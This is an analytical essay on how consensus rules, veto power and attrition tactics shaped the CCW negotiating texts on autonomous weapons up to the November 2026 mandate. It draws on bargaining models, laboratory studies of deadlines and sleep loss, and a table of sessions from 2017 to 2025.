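# How negotiation procedure and attrition tactics shape AI arms control texts

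## How the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reaches decisions

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or limits particular weapons because they cause excessive injury or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Since 2014 its parties have held talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no state present formally objects.

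In November 2026 the Review Conference, the treaty's highest meeting, had to decide what these talks should produce next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. The conference instead adopted a mandate for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether that instrument will be legally binding. Løvold supports a treaty, but others describe the same result. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, found no agreement on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

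The size of the majority depends on what is counted. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of non-governmental groups that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. Midway through the Review Conference the coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Some of the 98 may not be parties, and a state can favour a binding instrument without wanting talks to start at once. Even so, supporters of a treaty are not a minority in any of these counts.

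The obvious explanation for the gap is that Russia and the United States could refuse, so the other states had to write something both would accept. But delegations also worked out the final wording early on a Saturday morning, when they may have been short of people, sleep and time. Both explanations may be true. They call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the CCW works.

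### The treaty and its bodies

Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, calls the CCW an "umbrella treaty". A short framework contains the general articles, and separate protocols hold the rules on particular weapons. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war such as unexploded shells. A state that joins must accept at least two and may decline the rest. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that accepted it.

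The parties, formally called High Contracting Parties, meet once a year to set dates and budgets. A Review Conference, normally held every five years, can also adopt protocols. Either meeting can set a mandate, the sentence that specifies what a negotiating body may produce and by when.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the CCW's detailed work on autonomous weapons since 2017. Unlike the small panels of the same name that advise the UN Secretary-General on disarmament, it is open to every party and consists largely of diplomats. It can adopt a report and pass it to a higher CCW meeting, but it cannot make law or extend its own mandate. That mandate ran out at the end of 2026. A year earlier, SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, had pointed out that states would have to extend, adapt or replace the existing arrangements. If the Review Conference had agreed on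 nothing, the group would have lapsed. That default outcome suited governments that wanted no new rules much better than it suited other governments.

A diplomat from one of the parties chairs the GGE and drafts its text. A President presides over the Review Conference, and few governments seem to want the job. In 2025 the Eastern European group of states gave up its right to nominate the next President, according to the *CCW Report* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings. Reaching Critical Will found the reluctance unsurprising, given that some states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate at earlier meetings.

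Observers may attend meetings and can usually speak, but they take no part in decisions. They include states outside the treaty, UN agencies, the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations. When the first Review Conference opened in Vienna in 1995, 44 parties and 40 observer states took part, and 66 non-governmental organisations attended the public meetings, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996).

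### From Chair's draft to adopted report

The Chair writes the first draft of a GGE text. The documents that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for 2026 show the usual path. On 18 December 2025 the Chair issued a new version of the "rolling text", a set of draft elements for an instrument that the Chair had been revising from session to session since 2024. The GGE met for five days in March, after which the Chair summarised the session. The Chair issued another version of the rolling text on 5 June and a draft final report on 7 July. On 31 August, as the second five-day session opened, the Chair suggested further changes to one paragraph of the draft report. Delegations had had the July draft for about eight weeks when a revised draft came out on 3 September, one day before the session was due to end.

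When delegations amend a draft, disputed words go into square brackets, often with alternative wording beside them. At the November conference, for instance, "instrument or instruments" appeared as a possible substitute for "protocol". The brackets are removed when the objecting state withdraws its objection, when somebody finds a substitute, or when everyone else agrees to drop the words. An adopted report normally contains no brackets, and adoption requires that nobody object. One delegation can therefore keep a phrase in brackets until the others abandon it, without persuading them that the phrase is wrong.

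Chairs have long worked this way. The second part of the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) shows that the experts who prepared the first Review Conference in 1994 and 1995 already had a "Chairman's Rolling Text" before them. In January 1996 the conference's President, Johan Molander of Sweden, put forward a revised text on landmines which, according to the official record, "did not commit any delegation". That April the conference appointed "Friends of the Chair", diplomats who each consulted the others on one or two draft articles. Because such a text commits no one, a Chair can write a compromise before any government has endorsed it, and a government can disown the compromise at any time until it is adopted.

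### The written rule and the practice

Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a state can join a consensus while keeping reservations about parts of the text, and can put those reservations on record, as Adedeji Ebo and Katherine Prizeman, both officials at UNODA, explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026). They also note that several states may "hide behind" the one delegation that objects. This makes vetoes harder to count, since a wide disagreement then looks like the obstinacy of a single government.

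Article 8 of the Convention, which covers new protocols, does not mention consensus. Any party may propose a protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover. If a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference. The conference may agree on protocols, which it adopts "in the same manner as this Convention", so the procedure for adopting them depends on how states adopted the Convention in 1980.

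The states that negotiated the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted it without a vote, but only because they could not agree on how to vote. Rule 34 of the CCW's rules of procedure names no voting method and refers back to Article 8 of the Convention, Elvira Rosert writes in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief for IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. In 1995 the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised that a procedure followed because no decision had been made did not set a rule for future votes, and that the conference was free to choose a different one. In Rosert's reading, a majority of the parties could make that choice because it concerns procedure.

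The parties have never taken a decision by vote. When the Second Review Conference adopted its rules in 2001, the President read out a statement on Rule 34, recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001). It affirmed that the parties had proceeded by consensus in all deliberations and negotiations on the Convention and its protocols, and had taken no decision by vote. The statement describes past practice but does not forbid a vote, and the parties did not make it part of the rule. Still, a delegation that opposes voting can now cite the statement.

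The CCW's practice of deciding by consensus covers procedure as well as substance. In the week before the 2026 Review Conference, two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that Russia would consent to the agenda and rules of procedure only if observers faced new limits. Observers would speak only in one segment at the end of the day, which would stop if any party complained that a speaker had become political. Russia objected to the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say.

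At review conferences of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, a majority can settle a procedural dispute by immediate vote, as Ebo and Prizeman note. Løvold writes that the CCW does not allow this, while Rosert's reading of the rules suggests that it does. They probably disagree less than it appears, because the written rules seem to allow a vote but no meeting has yet been willing to hold one. A first vote would need a President willing to call it and a majority willing to risk the losing side walking out.

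In a 2026 article quoted by Løvold, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has moved "from an aspiration to a requirement", and that the parties can do nothing without it. Such a system is open to strategic exploitation, because any participant can gain disproportionate leverage by withholding agreement. At the UN General Assembly in 2024, Mexico made much the same complaint about disarmament bodies in general.

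Issar's account of leverage is persuasive, but her account of a gradual change needs some qualification, because there was no earlier period in which the CCW voted. States seem to have changed what they demand in return for not objecting. In 1995 the parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers by consensus. They had not finished revising the landmines protocol, so they agreed, also by consensus, to hold two more sessions, and they adopted the revision in May 1996. Thirty years later, one government demanded control over when other organisations could speak in return for accepting an agenda.

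### Why states defend consensus

The main practical argument for consensus is that it helps keep major military powers in the CCW. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties, and a rule on autonomous weapons that left them out would miss many of the armed forces most likely to use such weapons. Critics such as Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, object that consensus lets individual great powers block decisions. Defenders can reply that this ability to block decisions is a large part of why those powers attend. None of the five has joined the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which other states negotiated outside the CCW.

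Rosert favors majority voting but accepts much of the case for consensus. Writing for IFSH, she argues that states are more likely to comply with a norm they have all agreed to. She also argues that governments opposed to a norm shift their positions when they regularly hear the arguments for it, which they would no longer do if its supporters left for a separate forum. She proposes keeping consensus as the aim and allowing a two-thirds vote as a fallback.

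Another argument for consensus is about security. Disarmament Insight (2012), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, set it out for the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva forum that can decide only by consensus. The rule there protects a state from a large majority imposing an outcome that would endanger its national security. In return, an isolated state has an unwritten duty not to block except in extreme need. The argument holds only as long as states honour that duty, which nobody can enforce. The timing of observers' speeches hardly seems to count as extreme need.

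The security argument is also weaker in the CCW than it first appears, since no state is subject to a protocol it has not accepted. A government that lost a vote could stay out, but it would lose influence over the wording. Ebo and Prizeman point out that diplomats treat consensus texts as "agreed language", which they can reuse in later talks without renegotiating it. A state that cares about autonomous weapons may reasonably want a say in that language, even if it never intends to join the treaty.

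Consensus also gives small states the same formal power as large ones. Monaco, which took part in the 2001 Review Conference, could have stopped a decision as easily as the United States. Whether small states benefit much in practice is less clear. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, from an alliance of civil society groups, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the powers that have persistently used the rule to block proposals on autonomous weapons. A small state that held up a conference alone would risk aid, trade or an alliance in a way that these four would not. However, the rule can also protect small states in ways that a list of public objections would miss, because a Chair may never propose a sentence that is sure to draw an objection.

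### Veto effect and attrition effect

A *veto effect* is a change made to a text because a state could block the whole decision. In the simplest example, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the November 2026 mandate. The other states wrote "elaborate" instead because otherwise there would have been no mandate.

An *attrition effect* is a change in a text that happens because other states lacked the people, time or energy to resist it. Suppose a ministry has sent one diplomat to Geneva, and at two in the morning another delegation proposes deleting a phrase her government cares about. She has been in the room since nine, she cannot reach her capital, and the allies who would have backed her have left to catch their flights, so she lets the phrase go. If the proposal had come at noon earlier in the week, she would have defended the phrase, and the other delegation, which did not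 care very much about the deletion, would have given way.

A second colleague or another day would have been enough to restore the words in the diplomat's case. Neither would have helped in the Russian case if Moscow's position was as firm as the reports suggest, and only a different decision rule or a different Russian policy could have kept "negotiate" in the text.

In real meetings, states combine the veto with attrition. A state that can block a decision can use its veto to wait out the others, because delay harms it less than it harms the states that need an agreement. As those states tire, they may concede more than the blocking state required.

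An *attrition tactic* is a move that makes it harder for other delegations to continue negotiating, such as a late amendment, a dispute over the agenda or a push into overtime. Outsiders can often see the tactic but can only infer its effect. Russia's objection over observers threw the first day of a five-day Review Conference into disarray and certainly took time from the other delegations, but this does not show that it changed the final text or that Russia intended to cause delay. Russia may simply have wanted to stop the European Union's speeches.

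### CCW texts on autonomous weapons since 2013

- **November 2013:** decision by the annual meeting of parties to hold informal expert talks in 2014.
- **2014 and 2015:** reports on the informal talks, which the Chairs wrote on their own responsibility.
- **April 2016:** recommendations from the informal experts to the Fifth Review Conference.
- **December 2016:** decision by the Fifth Review Conference to set up the GGE.
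- **November 2017:** first GGE report.
- **August 2018:** GGE report with ten "possible guiding principles".
- **August 2019:** GGE report with eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed that November.
- **April 2021:** Chair's summary of the 2020 discussions, without the status of an agreed report.
- **December 2021:** mandate from the Sixth Review Conference to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures by consensus.
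- **July 2022:** GGE report on that year's two sessions.
- **May 2023:** GGE report on limits that follow from the existing law of armed conflict.
- **November 2023:** mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which ran until the end of 2026.
- **2024:** first versions of the Chair's rolling text.
- **May 2025:** revised rolling text.
- **18 December 2025:** revised rolling text for the March 2026 session.
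- **5 June 2026:** last separate version of the rolling text.
- **7 July 2026:** Chair's draft of the GGE's final report.
- **3 September 2026:** revised draft of the final report.
- **September 2026:** final GGE report to the Seventh Review Conference.
- **21 November 2026:** mandate from the Seventh Review Conference to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

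## What bargaining models and experiments say about vetoes, deadlines and fatigue

Economists and political scientists have modelled the veto effect and the attrition effect, mostly for two bargainers who argue over a single quantity. CCW meetings are more complicated, but the models help us work out what each effect would do by itself and so recognise it in a real draft.

### A veto worked in numbers

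Suppose delegates could score any text on autonomous weapons for strength, from 0 for no text to 10 for a complete ban with inspections. If they agree on nothing, the default outcome is 0. The majority wants a text at 8. One state, which can block agreement, wants a text at 1, perhaps a page that restates existing law. Each state likes a text less the further its score is from the one it wants.

For the blocking state, failure lies one point from what it wants, so it accepts any text from 0 to 2 but would rather have no text than a 3. The majority prefers even a 1 to nothing. The two sides can therefore agree only on texts between 0 and 2. Harvard's Program on Negotiation calls a side's limit its "reservation price" and the range that both sides would accept the "zone of possible agreement".

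Stamina cannot raise the result above 2, because the blocking state would lose nothing by refusing a 3 even if the majority sent ten more lawyers and negotiated for four more nights. Stamina can matter within the bargaining zone. If the majority controls the last draft and can present it as final, it will propose a 2. If the blocking state controls it, it will propose a 1. The majority's worst likely result is therefore seven points short of what it wanted. The veto accounts for six of those points, and at most one depends on staff, time or drafting skill.

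Those proportions change with the blocking state's position. Suppose it wants a 4 instead of a 1. Failure is now four points away, so it accepts anything up to 8, which is what the majority wants. Its veto no longer rules out any text the majority cares about, and the whole range from 4 to 8 is open to bargaining. Attrition can therefore do the most damage when the blocking state is moderate and the least when it is extreme.

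The default outcome matters as much. The blocking state would accept more if failure became worse for it, for instance because the others would open talks elsewhere without it. If it still wants a 1 but now dislikes failure as much as a text three points away, it will accept anything up to 4, and the majority can gain two points without outlasting anyone.

All this assumes that everyone knows the limit. In practice only the blocking government knows it, and its diplomats can say they will accept nothing above 1 when they would accept a 2. The others have to guess whether this is a bluff, and they usually test it by refusing to settle, though they lose something by waiting.

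### What another round costs

Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) analyses two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. If one player refuses the other's proposal, they go on to another round. In one version of the model, each player loses a fixed amount every round.

Suppose states A and B take turns proposing how to split 100 points, and with each round of delay A loses 1 point and B loses 3. Suppose also that A expects to keep 60 whenever it proposes. When B proposes one round earlier, it must offer A 59, because A could refuse, lose 1 point and then keep 60. That leaves B with 41. When A proposes the round before that, B will accept 38, because refusing would mean losing 3 points and then getting 41. A therefore keeps 62, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps 60. Any figure below 100 leads to the same contradiction, so the only consistent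 outcome is that A keeps everything when it proposes. If B makes the first proposal, it keeps 1 point, the amount A saves by not waiting for its own turn.

Rubinstein's result seems relevant to Geneva, where another night of talks is much easier for a delegation of fifteen than for a delegation of one. But the result is implausibly sharp, since State A would also take everything if the costs were 1 and 1.01. Two laboratory experiments with fixed costs and unlimited rounds gave the model only limited support. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* covers a different version, in which the players discount later payoffs at different rates. Learning and fairness mattered there alongside rational calculation, and the players tended to refuse offers they thought unfair.

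The model also has no veto limit, since either player would prefer any positive share to endless disagreement. If the model is combined with the numerical example above, a difference in costs helps decide where between 1 and 2 the text ends up, but it cannot move the text to 3.

### Wars of attrition

Some disputes allow no compromise, because a phrase either stays in the text or goes. Each side then waits for the other to give up. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which each player chooses a time to concede if the other has not already done so. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988), which gives the game a general treatment, credits John Maynard Smith with introducing it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals.

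Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004) derive the equilibrium, in which each side's rate of conceding equals the other side's hourly cost divided by what the other side stands to win. Suppose a phrase is worth 10 to each of two delegations, and another hour of argument costs the small delegation 2 and the large one 1. The small delegation is indifferent between leaving and staying another hour if the large one has a 20 per cent chance of giving up in that hour, since 20 per cent of 10 is 2. The large delegation needs only a 10 per cent chance. For both to keep fighting, each must be indifferent, because otherwise one would leave at once or refuse to leave at all. So the large delegation gives up at a rate of 20 per cent an hour and the small one at 10 per cent.

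In this equilibrium, the large delegation gives up twice as fast, so the small delegation, which has the higher costs, wins two times out of three. Raising the small delegation's costs further would make it win more often. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this equilibrium "quirky" and notes that earlier theorists found it troubling and thought the weaker player should concede immediately. The full-information game does have equilibria in which that happens, but it also has equilibria in which the stronger player concedes immediately, and nothing in the game itself selects between them.

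Private information removes most of the oddity. Levin adds a small probability that either player is a type that never gives up, such as a delegation with unconditional instructions. If that probability is 1 in 100 for each delegation, Levin's formula, with the costs above, gives a 90 per cent chance that the small delegation concedes at the start.

Once a delegation is sure that its opponent is immovable, it has no reason to stay, so in equilibrium both sides must become sure at the same moment. The large delegation is twice as likely to give up in any given hour, so its opponent would become sure in half the time. The two times can match only if the small delegation is very likely to concede at the outset.

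In Myatt's model, each player knows how much it values the prize but has only a general idea of how much the other does. If one player has a weaker reputation, in a precise statistical sense, it almost always gives up at once, even when it values the prize more. This result is exact only in the limit, as the probability that an opponent will never give up (or a similar disturbance) shrinks toward zero. With a larger disturbance, that player gives up quickly but not instantly. Myatt concludes that the war of attrition cannot by itself explain why real disputes drag on.

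In CCW negotiations, a small delegation that expects to lose a contest of endurance may therefore never start one. The record would then contain no late-night argument, amendment or complaint, and an outsider would see a phrase that nobody defended. Attrition's largest effects may occur without late-night sessions, so those sessions are a poor measure of it.

Levin's notes also cover the case in which many players wait for one of them to act. His example is a group of penguins at the edge of the water, each waiting for another to jump in and show whether there are sharks. If there are ten penguins, each is prepared to wait nine times as long as it would with a single companion, because any of the other nine might jump. Something similar probably happens when forty delegations want to keep a phrase and one of them has to use up goodwill defending it at two in the morning. A large majority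 can lose words that every one of its members would have defended alone. I would be cautious about applying the arithmetic to delegations, since they talk to each other, but they still face the problem of who speaks up, and regional groups agree on a spokesperson partly to solve it.

### Why states hold out longer for a text that will last

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models treaty bargaining as a war of attrition. Two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Until one gives way, both lose out each year they go without an agreement. Once they have a deal, each has to trust the other not to cheat.

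Each state's rate of conceding again depends on the other's situation. It equals the other state's yearly loss from holding out, divided by the value of the prize, which is the difference between the two deals added up over all future years, with later years discounted. In Fearon's example, each state loses five times the yearly difference between the deals for every year without agreement, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The prize is then worth ten years of that difference, so each state concedes at a rate of one half per year, and the two agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

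Now suppose that leaders care more about the future and discount it by only 5 per cent. The prize doubles in value and each state concedes half as fast. By the same formula, the chance of agreement within a year drops to about 39 per cent. Political scientists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon accepts this, but his main point is that the same expectation makes it worth holding out longer for better terms, because the gains from a deal will last longer.

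The stakes in negotiating wording on autonomous weapons look high, because agreed language carries over from one text to the next. If Fearon is right, the governments that take the subject seriously should argue longest over single words.

In a second version of the model, each state knows its own cost of going without a deal but not the other's. The state with the lower cost holds out longer, and by doing so proves that it can do without the agreement. If costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, a state with a cost of 2 concedes immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 holds out for about seventeen.

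In Fearon's model, the cost of holding out is the harm a state suffers while no agreement exists, and a government that wants no new rules on autonomous weapons may suffer none. The burden of attending the talks, in salaries, hotel bills and lost sleep, is separate. Larger delegations for poor states would reduce that burden but not the harm from having no agreement. When a state outlasts the others only because it does not mind having no text, its advantage comes from the default outcome, so it belongs with the veto effect even though it looks like endurance.

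Fearon acknowledges that his assumption of two fixed deals is restrictive. If states can offer compromises freely and know each other's interests, the standard models predict immediate agreement. With private information, the models have several equilibria, and in some of them tough states still use delay to show that they are tough. Disputes over wording in a CCW draft fall between two fixed deals and free compromise, because chairs can often, but not always, find a third verb.

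He also offers an explanation for weak texts that involves neither vetoes nor fatigue. If governments think nobody could monitor or enforce an agreement, they have little reason to bargain seriously and may settle for vague commitments that serve other political purposes. Software is hard to inspect, so this could explain some of the vagueness in CCW texts.

Meeting organisers can change the consequences of waiting by setting a deadline, but the models do not imply that more time always helps or always hurts. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) studies negotiations in which some delay is useful because it makes the parties more open about what they know. A deadline can lead to stalling, where the parties stop making concessions and resume only at the end, and then extending it hurts them. It can also lead to deadlock, where concessions stop for good, and then extending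 it helps. A Chair deciding whether to stop the clock at midnight would need to know which of these is happening.

### What deadlines do in the laboratory

In the four laboratory experiments in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988), pairs bargained under a fixed time limit, and a striking share of their agreements came in the last seconds. Changing the bargaining conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing. Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In one sample that Williams described in 1983, 70 per cent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day itself.

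The students in these experiments had been bargaining for minutes and were presumably not exhausted, so last-minute agreement is weak evidence of fatigue. We would expect states to adopt a CCW text in the final hour, after days without movement, even if every delegation were well rested.

The effect of deadlines on the chance of agreement is less settled. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that high time pressure made negotiators concede more and made agreement more likely. The effect on their behaviour was stronger when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and weaker when the opponent was inflexible and used tough tactics. CCW talks are complicated and usually include at least one inflexible government, so this evidence only modestly supports using a deadline to force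 a deal.

A later experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey found the opposite effect on agreement. In 2014 and 2015, 360 students worked in pairs, playing two department heads who had to divide a salary budget. A general knowledge quiz decided who counted as the higher performer. The students learned that the higher performer had received 14,000 points in the past and the lower performer 7,000. A die roll then set the new budget at 15,000 or 27,000. Pairs that failed to agree earned nothing from the bargaining.

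When pairs had ten minutes to bargain, 4.5 per cent failed to agree, compared with 31.4 per cent at 90 seconds and 38.1 per cent at 45 seconds. Typing speed does not explain the difference, because pairs had time to exchange several offers even in the shortest sessions. Time pressure did the most harm when the opening proposals were far apart. Pairs that agreed reached much the same terms regardless of time pressure, except that equal splits were somewhat rarer when it was high.

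The difference from the earlier results may come from the quiz and the remembered salaries, which gave both students a reason to think they deserved more. Governments bring stronger convictions than that to a disarmament conference. If the Bilkent result carries over, rushing a divided meeting mainly raises the risk of ending with no text. That risk most helps the state that minds failure least, so a tight deadline can strengthen a veto even if it doesn't tire anyone.

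Experience may weaken these effects, so they may be smaller among career diplomats. Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Players rejected about 60 per cent of offers under time pressure and 20 per cent without it, but the gap disappeared when they played repeatedly.

A deadline that ends the talks for everyone puts pressure on everyone, but negotiators tend to overlook this. *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004) examines this mistake. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases*, Moore found that even experienced negotiators expected a shared deadline to hurt them and help the other side. They therefore kept their deadlines secret, although an opponent who knows that time is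 short has reason to concede sooner.

*Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports that negotiators gained from revealing a final deadline whether their alternatives to a deal were good or bad. Francesca Gino and Moore gave the same advice in a 2008 study, but this part of the evidence calls for caution. Moore (2024) states that Gino collected and analysed the data for that study, and Harvard investigators concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Moore does not say there whether the 2008 data are sound.

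For the CCW, the important distinction is between a deadline for the meeting and a deadline for one delegation. Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, an article from a Spanish business school, separates final deadlines, which burden all parties, from time costs, which can burden one party more than another. The last day of a GGE mandate is a final deadline, while a delegation's Saturday morning flight home is a deadline only for that delegation. In a two-person experiment, a player who leaves ends the negotiation, but a delegation that leaves a consensus meeting gives up its right to object, and the others carry on without it. Other delegations can exploit its departure time, so announcing it would usually be unwise.

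Waiting can also make people more willing to settle because they have already invested time. Duke Fuqua's *When Waiting Pays* describes three studies in which people bargained over mugs, tumblers and USB drives. Some were run in person with students and others online with more than 400 American adults. An unexpected delay consistently made buyers more likely to complete the purchase, and a 90-second delay sometimes raised the price they paid. Delegates who have sat in Geneva for two weeks may feel a similar need to bring something home, though bargaining over small purchases is very different from negotiating a diplomatic mandate.

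Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated a well-known 2002 experiment which had found that evenly spaced deadlines imposed from outside improve people's work. They found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. The experiment studied individual procrastination, so it does not bear directly on bargaining, but the failed replication is a reason not to rely heavily on any single small study from that period.

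### Bargaining after a night without sleep

The best-known experiment on sleep loss and bargaining did not find the increase in concessions we would expect if fatigue makes delegates give in. In *Bargaining and Trust* (Anderson and Dickinson 2010), sixteen healthy young adults played games for real money after 36 hours without sleep, and again when rested. A second group of sixteen played twice when rested, to show whether repetition alone changed anything. Partners were anonymous.

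After the sleepless night, participants were more likely to refuse an unequal offer in the ultimatum game, even though refusing left them with nothing. In another game, they were less likely to trust their partner with all their money. Anderson and Dickinson suggest that people who have not slept decide more by emotion and try harder to avoid unfair treatment.

This study is weak evidence for any general rule, because it had only sixteen participants and kept them awake for 36 hours, longer than most delegates go without sleep. But it casts doubt on the common assumption that tired people yield. At a consensus meeting, sleep loss could lead a delegate to object angrily as easily as to give in. Which happens may depend on how much effort it takes to refuse. In the ultimatum game, the player has to answer anyway, and refusing is one of the answers. A tired diplomat who wants to save a phrase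 has to notice the change, understand it, ask for the floor and speak against colleagues who want to go to bed.

### From student pairs to national delegations

Laboratory bargainers decide for themselves and keep what they win, whereas diplomats work under instructions. A delegate whose instructions forbid a concession cannot make it, however tired she is. Fatigue probably matters most for points that her instructions do not cover and on which she would normally call her capital, such as a new adjective, a changed order of clauses or substitute wording proposed at one in the morning.

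Night sessions make it easier for some delegations than for others to call their capitals for instructions. When it is two in the morning in Geneva in November, it is eight in the evening in Washington and nine in the morning in Beijing. In most of Africa and Europe, and in Moscow, the relevant officials are asleep. A laboratory experiment in which both players sit in the same building does not reproduce this difference.

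Large delegations also work in shifts. One diplomat can sleep while another drafts, and a lawyer can check a sentence against earlier texts while a colleague talks to allies. In the sleep and deadline experiments, each player faces the pressure alone, so the results cannot show how much of it a team removes. The later comparison of delegation sizes addresses this more directly, though it cannot measure fatigue.

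The number of parties also differs. When two parties bargain, each knows who refused, and a refusal ends the deal. Among more than a hundred states, a delegation can stay silent and hope that an ally objects, and a Chair can treat the silence as consent. Diplomats also meet again next year, which gives them reasons to keep promises and to avoid being the one who prolongs a late session. One-shot experiments with anonymous partners remove these reasons by design.

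The laboratory results make it unsafe to infer exhaustion from a late agreement, or to assume that exhausted people concede. They do not measure how much wording a tired delegation loses in Geneva.

### Signs that separate the two effects in a real text

An analyst with the drafts, statements and timetable can still look for signs that favour one explanation over the other. The signs below follow from the models and from the differences between a laboratory and a conference.

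| What to check | Sign of a veto effect | Sign of an attrition effect |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier position of the objecting state | It made the same objection on the first day, or in earlier sessions | It raised the point late, or had accepted similar words before |
| Moment of the change | The change comes at any hour | The change comes in overtime, after some delegations have left |
| Defenders of the lost words | They are present and put their regret on record | They are absent, silent or down to one person |
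| Extent of the change | The text stops where the objecting state had said it would settle | The text goes further than that state had asked |
| Words that disappear | Words that conflict with the objecting state's known policy | Words that mainly thinly staffed delegations were defending |
| The next session | The words stay out while the rule and the policy stay the same | The words return once delegations have time and people, and the objecting state lets them pass |

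The last row is the most informative because it comes closest to an experiment. If a phrase returns when negotiators have more time and staff, while the objecting state's policy and the consensus rule stay the same, a shortage of time or staff is the most likely reason it was dropped. The test is hard to apply because diplomats seldom reopen agreed language, so a phrase removed through fatigue can stay out for years.

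An early and constant objection is good evidence that a government cares, but it does not show the limit of what that government would accept. In the numerical example, the blocking state says 1 in every session, although it would accept 2. What a state has accepted in other forums, or in its own national policy, is a better guide to its limit. If its armed forces already follow a rule, its refusal to include the rule in a CCW text may be a bargaining position, although it may also object to making a national policy an international duty.

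The time of a change to the text is the weakest sign of attrition, because agreements cluster strongly at deadlines anyway. It becomes useful when combined with a list of who was still present.

Intent is harder still to establish. *False Negotiations* describes an experiment on people who negotiate without wanting an agreement, because they gain by stalling until an outside change improves their position. They used competitive tactics that hampered the talks but tried to keep the process alive, since walking away could have endangered their position. A delegation that disputes the agenda every year and never leaves the CCW fits that description, whether it is stalling or sincerely objects to the agenda. The difference may matter little for the wording of the text.

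## Agendas, meeting days and late closings in the autonomous weapons talks, 2017 to 2025

The CCW's sessions between 2017 and 2025 offer a first chance to apply those signs to real texts. The evidence is uneven, because most of the detailed accounts come from Ray Acheson and colleagues at Reaching Critical Will, who followed the meetings closely but also want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will is a project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now called Stop Killer Robots).

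Official reports confirm the dates of each session, the participating states, the adopted wording, and whether the meetings were formal or informal. They usually omit the closing hour and the names of the states that objected. Other observers' accounts can fill some of the gaps, but they are not always independent of one another. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen cite Reaching Critical Will for several details of the 2018 bargaining in their SIPRI review of that year, *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

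The table covers the GGE and the annual meetings and Review Conferences that set its mandate. A dash means the official papers give a date but no hour.

| Year | GGE days granted | GGE days used | Closing time | What fell away before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 5 | – | One of two sessions |
| 2018 | 10 | 10 | About 1:10 am (August); 11:55 pm (November) | A mandate to negotiate; the word "benefits"; three of the ten days proposed for 2019 |
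| 2019 | 7 | 7 | 3:08 am (August) | "Human control"; a line on gender and racial bias |
| 2020 | 10 | 5 | No agreed report | One of two sessions |
| 2021 | 10 to 20 | 20 | – | A recommendation on the next mandate; extra days for 2022 |
| 2022 | 10 | 7 formal, 3 informal | – | Most of the draft report's substance; half the days most states wanted for 2023 |
| 2023 | 10 | 10 | – | A commitment to negotiate binding rules |
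| 2024 | 10 | 10 | No final text due | – |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 | Annual meeting over in 31 minutes | Two days of the annual meeting and its general debate |

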